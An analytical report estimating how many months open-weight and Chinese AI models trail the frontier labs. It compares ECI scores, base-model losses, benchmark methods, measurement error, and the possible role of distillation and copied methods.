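Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the highest ECI rose 17.3 points in 14 months, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points takes 6.4 months. Epoch AI also compares the gap between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

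Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an ECI of 151.6. Three days after Kimi K2.6 was released, on April 23, 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record for closed models to 159.35, making the gap 7.75 points.

| Calculation for Kimi K2.6 on April 23, 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| Match to the first closed model above it, Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 5.1 months |
| Match to a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
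| Divide by 15 points a year | 6.2 months |
| Divide by 13 points a year | 7.2 months |

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45 in November. Simple matching assumes that closed models stayed at 150 until Gemini 3 Pro came out. A straight line between the two scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which adds almost two months to the lag of a model that scored 151.6. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both stepped and straight-line series, and explains that drawing lines between record-setting models keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

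Near-ties cause bigger problems for matching. GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model, came out on April 7, 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150.00, so it is matched to GPT-5 and its lag is 8 months. If it had scored 0.1 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been matched to Gemini 3 Pro, with a lag of 4.6 months. Simple matching puts the best open models of January to April 2026 between 5 and 8 months behind, so Epoch AI must have treated near-ties differently or included later months to get an average lag of four months.

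Dividing the score gap by a trend has a different weakness, because the result changes whenever the leader raises the record. On April 20, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the closed record, or 4.9 months at a trend of 15 points a year. Three days later it was 6.2 months behind, although neither its score nor the date when closed models first reached that score had changed.

The choice of rate matters even more. Epoch AI tested how well eight types of trend line predicted later results. On three of four measures, including the ECI, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. If 15 points a year is right for reasoning models, the rate for non-reasoning models would be 5 to 7.5 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would equal 13 to 19 months. The faster rate may also be too fast for other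 kinds of work, since the three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is most effective.

### Microsoft's base model on OpenAI's test

The ECI measures finished models, so a lag in ECI reflects differences in post-training as well as pretraining. The only public comparison of two companies' base models on the same text comes from Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-out code with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

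Some inputs to the calculation are firmer than others.

| Model | Loss | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-2 base model | 0.819 | Announced October 15, 2026 | Microsoft's own figure |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | March 5, 2026 | Reported chart value only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | "same ballpark" as MAI-2 | July 9, 2026 | No separate figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | November 17, 2026 | Agrees with OpenAI's rounded 0.76 |
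| Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.732 | By November 22, 2026 | Reported chart value only |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the July date, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) confirms the one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Matching is simple. OpenAI released a model at about Microsoft's level on July 9, four and a half months before it disclosed its losses on November 22.

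One way to convert a difference in loss into months is to divide it by the rate at which loss has been falling. MAI-2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 0.819 − 0.761 = 0.058 nats. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.110 nats in 8.4 months, or 0.013 a month. The lag is then 0.058 ÷ 0.013, or about four and a half months. An error of 0.005 in the reading for GPT-5.4 would change that by only about a week, but measuring the trend over a different period gives a very different lag.

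| Period used for OpenAI's rate | Fall in loss per year | Microsoft's lag behind GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 (March to November 2026) | 0.156 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 (March 2023 to November 2026) | 0.041 | 17 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 (March 2023 to March 2026) | 0.014 | 4.1 years |

The four-year answer can't be right about the past, because four years before November 2026 OpenAI's newest model was GPT-3.5, whose loss of 0.986 was far worse than Microsoft's 0.819. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.819 to 0.761 only in the second half of 2026, so we should use that period's rate. The slow rate instead gives the time it would take to make up the gap if progress returned to its earlier pace.

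The 2026 trend line passes 0.819 in early July, within days of GPT-5.6 Sol's release. This timing supports Suleyman's rather vague comparison and explains why the two methods agree closely here.

Converting compute requires the floor E and the exponent α from the scaling law, and OpenAI says that it doesn't know the floor. The ratio of effective compute is

((0.819 − E) ÷ (0.761 − E))^(1/α)

One estimate of yearly growth in effective compute is about tenfold, combining Greenblatt's 3.5 times for hardware with about 3 times for better methods. The growth can also come from OpenAI's own losses, by applying the same scaling law to GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2. The exponent then cancels, which leaves

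lag = 8.4 months × ln((0.819 − E) ÷ (0.761 − E)) ÷ ln((0.871 − E) ÷ (0.761 − E))

With α = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Floor E | OpenAI's advantage in effective compute | Lag at tenfold yearly growth | Lag at the growth implied by OpenAI's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 6.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 10.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.6 | 22 times | 16 months | 5.0 months |

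The last column hardly changes, because an error in the floor affects the gap and the growth rate in the same direction. The middle column pairs a gap from one source with a growth rate from another, so the error remains. The last column is therefore more reliable for a comparison over such a short stretch of the curve. But it uses the same losses and dates as the division by the 2026 trend, so it is not a third independent estimate.

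Counting GPU-days instead would give a far larger lag. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained the model on 16,000 GB200 GPUs for 38 days. That is about 600,000 GPU-days, compared with 9 to 12 million for GPT-6 Astra if Infobae's unsourced duration is right. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a ratio of 15 to 20 corresponds to a lag of more than two years. But some of OpenAI's total went into reinforcement learning, which Microsoft's figure leaves out, and Microsoft may have used its chips more efficiently. Actual compute is therefore a poor substitute for effective compute in this formula.

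The test may favor OpenAI, because its choices of data and design are likely to suit the code it uses to guide its pretraining. Microsoft might be closer to OpenAI on news or science. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

### Which dates and which models

The four and a half months run from when OpenAI reached Microsoft's level to November 22. The time between the two companies reaching that level is shorter, because Microsoft reached it before November 22. Exame reports that the 38 days of pretraining fell in August and September, and that the model was still in post-training on October 15.

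| OpenAI's date for GPT-5.6 Sol | Microsoft's date for MAI-2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview, June 26 | OpenAI's disclosure, November 22 | 4.9 months |
| General release, July 9 | OpenAI's disclosure, November 22 | 4.5 months |
| General release, July 9 | Announcement, October 15 | 3.2 months |
| General release, July 9 | End of pretraining, September | 2.0 to 2.7 months |

The lowest figure understates OpenAI's lead because it compares the end of Microsoft's pretraining with the release of a finished OpenAI product. OpenAI has not published the date it finished pretraining GPT-5.6 Sol, but if that was three months before release, for example, the lag between the two base models would be 5.0 to 5.7 months.

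Release dates also depend on more than a developer's ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* reports that the US government directed OpenAI to limit the June 26 preview to selected partners. The delay was much longer for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI's data lists as published on December 20, 2024 and released on April 16, 2025. Any model matched to o3 is almost four months further behind if the gap is measured from publication.

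Unreleased models cause a similar problem. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, is 0.087 nats ahead of MAI-2. At the 2026 rate of improvement up to GPT-6.2, MAI-2 is 6.7 months behind the internal model, compared with 4.5 months behind GPT-6.2. If the trend includes the internal model, the rate is faster and the lag behind that model is about 5.4 months. Comparing MAI-2 with the internal model is arguably fairer, because MAI-2 was also unfinished when Microsoft announced it, while OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2.

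The gap in months also depends on what counts as the leader. Kimi K2.6 was 7.75 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model, but only 5.8 points behind the average of GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. At 15 points a year, it was 6.2 months behind the best model and 4.6 months behind the average. The first figure measures the lag behind the frontier, while the second is closer to the lag behind a typical leading company.

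### Which tests, and how much error

When two developers are close, the choice of benchmark can decide which is behind. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol 60 to 59 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the company's index for coding agents, Sol led 80 to 77, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

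The pattern was similar in November. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 to 62 on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI reported that Astra led by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. According to Mynavi News, that comparison leaves out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable 5.2. Astra also cost about 5 percent as much as Fable on that test, so its lead could be wider at equal cost.

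Statistical error adds months of uncertainty to lags estimated from ECI scores. Epoch AI's intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) overlap. Most recent models have intervals that reach about 3 points below their score and 7 or 8 above it. This suggests that much of the error comes from the scale and affects all models alike. If so, it would largely cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If the remaining uncertainty in the gap were 3 points either way, Kimi K2.6's lag of 6.2 months could be from 3.8 to 8.6 months.

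An error in the difference between two models' scores changes the lag less when the leader is improving quickly, because each month of progress covers a larger difference. An error of 0.005 nats in the difference in loss between MAI-2 and GPT-6.2 would change the lag by less than two weeks at OpenAI's 2026 rate, but by more than four months at the rate from 2023 to early 2026.

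## What the published estimates of the gap show

### Leads among the top laboratories

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead as of mid-2026 was OpenAI o1's, which lasted a little over three months. Recent leads have been even shorter. The table lists the released models that set a record from August 2025 to June 2026, using Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores.

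| Record holder | Released | ECI | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | unbeaten in mid-June |

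Leads are shorter partly because companies release models more often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the time between leading releases averaged 213 days in the period up to 2024 and 51 days in the current period of AI agents. In four of the six changes of record holder in the table, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI as a company was out of first place for only 23 days.

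These leads are also small compared with the errors in the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 0.3 points less. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and led for two weeks from February 19. In the later scores, after Epoch AI had refitted the index with more results, it had 155.1 points and never led.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them at 166.

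### Reports about Google's and OpenAI's pretraining

Gemini 3 Pro's lead was brief, but it started discussion about whether Google had moved ahead in pretraining. The Information reported in late 2025 that the model owed its strength to better pretraining, an area where OpenAI had recently struggled. It also reported that Sam Altman had told his researchers to prepare for "rough vibes". The article reports what people inside the industry believed and includes no measurement of either company's base models.

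Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) made a more specific claim in *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis article. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) They wrote that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that it then deployed broadly in a new frontier model. They gave no source for this claim, which they used to support their argument that Google's chips are better than people think.

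The losses OpenAI published a year later are mostly consistent with the claim, since they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 is the exception, so the claim depends heavily on the words "broadly deployed".

Google has not published losses on a text that other companies have also used, so there is no similar check on its pretraining. There is now fairly good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but the claim that Google's was better is still an inference from Gemini 3's scores and from what journalists heard.

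OpenAI also retook first place after 23 days with GPT-5.2 Pro. If GPT-5.2's base model was about as good as GPT-4's, OpenAI did this mainly with post-training, which would mean that a lab can lead the ECI with a weaker base model than its rival's.

By the following summer, SemiAnalysis had reversed its view of the two companies. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and that Google's chance of reaching the frontier again had "dropped to zero". They blamed departures from Google's reinforcement learning teams and its decision to sell so much of its computing capacity to competitors. Eleven weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 and just behind the leaders. The forecast now looks much too confident. But the claim about OpenAI's pretraining, also published without evidence, fits the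 steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026.

### The jump with Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on April 7, 2026, and said it was a leap in cybersecurity. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

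In April, Mythos Preview reached the level that the trend predicted for early November, and GPT-5.5 reached the level predicted for late July. Mythos Preview was therefore 7 months ahead of the trend but only about three and a half months ahead of GPT-5.5, measured at the earlier pace of progress.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a known weakness. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to look for them. The model found only one minor problem in curl, which is heavily checked software.

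To measure general ability, Anthropic calculated its own version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart. That 8-point gain took two months, but would have taken about six at the earlier pace. The "over eight months" in the title comes from Anthropic's estimate that progress sped up 4.28 times after Opus 4.6. If the faster trend starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the speedup falls to 1.86 times, so the estimate depends heavily on a single model.

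The jump looks smaller on the public scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the blogger scaling01 (2026), converts Anthropic's figure to an ECI of 161 (90 percent interval 158 to 166). That is 5.5 points above Opus 4.6, or a little over four months of progress at 15 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same score 16 days after the announcement. Anthropic's public lead on general benchmarks was therefore probably very short, although its lead in writing exploits was real.

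Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since February 24, according to scaling01, so its private lead could have been longer. Measuring that lead would also require the date when GPT-5.5 was ready for internal use, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

Whether better pretraining caused the jump is also uncertain. Anthropic credits human research that it won't describe. Greenblatt infers, partly from Anthropic's supply of compute, that a larger or better pretraining run was a major cause. That would explain why Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, since it may have used a smaller base model. But so would a new post-training method that arrived too late for Opus 4.7. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and that the April version was much stronger. If Anthropic had finished pretraining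 before the early version, the improvement between the two versions came from post-training.

### Estimates for open-weight and Chinese models

Published estimates of how far followers trail the frontier mostly cover open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use "open" and "Chinese" interchangeably, although some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American.

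Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were three months behind on average, and raised its estimate to four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) matches scores on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks distinguishes public tests from private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

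| Estimate | Date | Metric | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | Average for the best open models | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Time between the first closed and first open model to pass each score | 8–10 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Same | 4–6 |
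| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | Match to an older closed model | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Match for Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | Match for Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Four agent benchmarks | Time for an open model to pass Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 | 4.8–6 |
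| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed half the time | Fitted trends | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | Match for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Match for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 |

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* offers a looser judgment that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. None of the lags estimated in the table is close to 18 months.

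### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The model was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about five months behind on the ECI. Scaling01 attributes the difference to agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of the first index. The ECI gives more credit for hard mathematics, and on FrontierMath Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Kimi K3 looked better still on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, where it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The list had no tests of long documents or cybersecurity, and no serious test of mathematics.

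The ECI figure for Kimi K3 is unofficial; the blogger calculated it from the first results. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. He estimated a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six months.

Private benchmarks give a lag of 8 to 10 months, almost twice the 4 to 6 months that public ones give. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train on material close to the public tests, or leave some of the questions in their data. But some of the difference may come from how people run the private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often send them to independent hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score. Two of the private benchmarks may also favor closed models, because OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, and the makers of ARC-AGI tested closed models through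 the developers' own APIs. The private estimate may therefore be somewhat too high, while the public one is probably too low.

The 17-benchmark analysis also uses a method that tends to produce longer lags. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 40 percent, and an open model doing the same. For example, closed models might have reached 40 percent ten months ago and 60 percent five months ago. If a new open model then raises the best open score from 35 to 60 percent, comparing only its final score gives a lag of five months. Counting every threshold it passed gives lags of five to ten months, because closed models passed the lower thresholds earlier.

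Raschka's figures tend to be low for the opposite reason, since most of them give the lag on the day a model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If the next release came 100 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days over that period and average 114. Raschka's lags at release show no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

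In cybersecurity, the estimated gap depends on the length of the task. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which puts it four months behind. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched the older Opus 4.5, which puts it about seven months behind. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because the test used few networks and because a model can fail a long attack through poor planning despite having the technical skill. Other cyber estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, measured by the length of cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

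Longer lags also appear outside cybersecurity. Open models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The short lags come mostly from indexes weighted heavily toward coding and agent tasks.

Researchers also disagree about whether followers are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models catch up in half the time with each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 in the era of agents. But if the era of agents is measured from GPT-5.2 instead, the time is about 6 months, which is well short of a halving, and three eras are too few to establish a law. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and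 has grown since.

Projections of these trends contradict one another. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would take the lead in less than a year. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. Trend lines from scaling01 show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

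Claims that followers catch up within weeks need particular care. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* cites GLM-5, an "Opus-like" model that Z.ai released within a week of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later scored GLM-5 at 146.5, nine points below Opus 4.6 and slightly below o3, which was then ten months old.

All these figures are backward-looking, so a sudden jump by the leader does not affect them until followers get close to the new level. After Mythos Preview, scaling01 therefore also estimated how long Chinese models would take to reach it. The estimate was 8.6 months based on Moonshot's trend and 11 months based on the trend for all Chinese models, compared with a backward-looking lag of about 5 months. A Chinese model may have reached that level sooner. Less than seven months after Mythos appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 on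 Raschka's index, and scaling01 considers Fable 5 roughly equal to Mythos Preview. But Artificial Analysis built that index, and Kimi K3 had looked much closer to the frontier on its other index than on the ECI.

### What finished models hide

Every estimate in the table compares finished models, so none of them measures pretraining itself. A follower's score also depends on its post-training, which can make up for a weak base model or hold back a strong one. A four-month lag between finished models could therefore correspond to a pretraining lag of two months or twelve.

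The limited evidence on Chinese models points to a larger gap in pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks that Kimi K3's post-training is closer to the frontier and its pretraining further behind. This is a judgment, since nobody has published the loss of Kimi K3's base model on the same text as an American one. The evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro is firmer. Its ECI of 149.7 is just below that of GPT-5, which came out 8.5 months earlier. If efficiency triples every year, Microsoft's comparison with its own new base model would put DeepSeek's pretraining methods 15 to 27 months behind Microsoft's. Part of that difference is due to Microsoft's model being six months newer, and Microsoft has an interest in making its own model look good.

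Release dates can also understate the gap between American and Chinese models, because Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after training. OpenAI waited 218 days after training ended to release GPT-4. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, would add about two months to the American lead to account for this difference.

### Copying data through a leader's outputs

If Dwarkesh Patel is right that data is the main driver of progress, and a model's outputs carry much of the value of its training data, followers should catch up quickly and cheaply. A leader can keep its training data secret, but it has to show customers its model's answers, and a competitor can train on those.

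Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges to distill a competitor's model. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly about coding with agents. ChinaTalk describes a September 2026 disclosure of a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

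These figures show that followers copy on a large scale, but they don't measure how much copying helps. ChinaTalk takes the average lag of 6 to 7 months for Chinese models and adds what they gain from following American companies, for a total of 13 to 14 months. The added figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of 13 months. It estimates from experiments such as those with DeepSeek-R1 that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months.

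Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a figure close to the observed lag, but a 16-fold advantage equals a 13-month lead only if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At a growth rate of 5.5-fold, which combines Greenblatt's estimate for hardware with Patel and Han's for data and recipes, the lead would be 19 or 20 months, leaving far more catching up to explain. Even if the 13-month baseline is right, the calculation doesn't identify distillation as the cause, because anything else that helped followers could account for the same 6.5 months.

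Recovering half of the 13 months is equivalent to a 4-fold increase in compute, the square root of the 16-fold increase for the full 13 months. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), in which Anson Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but not ten. Both estimates rely partly on the same experiments with DeepSeek-R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

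In those experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on the MATH competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the student scored 49.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5. Distillation transferred problem-solving ability much better than knowledge. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so distillation seems least useful where a follower's base model is weakest.

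The amount of copied text also suggests that the larger campaigns could improve a base model late in its training but could not replace the web text it starts from. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion needed to distill R1 but only a three-hundredth of the 30 trillion in Microsoft's pretraining. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total more than a trillion tokens, enough to make up a large part of a mid-training stage.

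Comparing training compute gives another rough check. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By these estimates, DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5's score 8.5 months later with about a seventh of the compute. If efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress over that time explains a factor of 2.2 and leaves a factor of about 3 for distillation and everything else. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now estimates for all of training, ordinary progress explains a factor of 5 and leaves hardly anything. The error in the GPT-5 estimate could also be much larger than either remainder.

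The timing of Kimi K3's release limits how much distillation can have contributed to it. Mowshowitz believes that Moonshot distilled from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and a pretraining run takes around three months, so any distillation from Fable 5 must have come in the last stages of training. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is far from a full explanation and attributes many of the gains to size, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Its preliminary score was also exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden acceleration to explain.

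Some of the apparent catching up may not be real. The White House warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled models can appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" at much lower cost, ASIS International reports. The longer lags on private benchmarks are consistent with this, but equally consistent with followers having prepared for the public tests without copying anyone.

### Other ways to catch up

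Followers can also copy methods. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and competitors who learn that something works know where to look. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

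Ho doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that learns a method on the day of a release still needs months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy what works. Leaders also learn methods from followers, especially from open models with published designs.

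If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer that waits six months can train a model of a given quality at half the cost. Chinese companies rent chips abroad and obtain some through smuggling, so their supply may be larger than it appears.

Leaders and followers also buy from some of the same suppliers. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new data sets and reinforcement learning environments. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower could train on nearly the same data as the leader without copying any outputs from the leader's model. This would support Patel's emphasis on data, but it would mean that followers buy much of their data instead of copying it.

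Chinese developers might also be more efficient because a shortage of chips forces them to be. DeepSeek has produced influential methods for saving compute. But Ho thinks companies with more compute are more likely to find new methods, since they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Compute alone isn't enough, though. Amazon has access to enormous data centers, but Raschka found that its open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

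CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argues that distillation speeds up each stage of training, runs on American hardware, and spreads when one Chinese developer releases a distilled model openly and others train on it. This spread makes the effect of distillation especially hard to measure, because a developer can benefit from Claude's outputs without using Claude directly.

New restrictions may soon provide a better test of distillation's effect. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who collect outputs for training. Anthropic reports early evidence that these measures have reduced the amount of data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation shortens the lag of Chinese models by 6.5 months and the restrictions hold, that lag should grow over the following year. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was still short in November, but Moonshot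 could have collected its data before the restrictions. Copying will probably remain easiest in programming, because agents still have to show the code they write and the commands they run.
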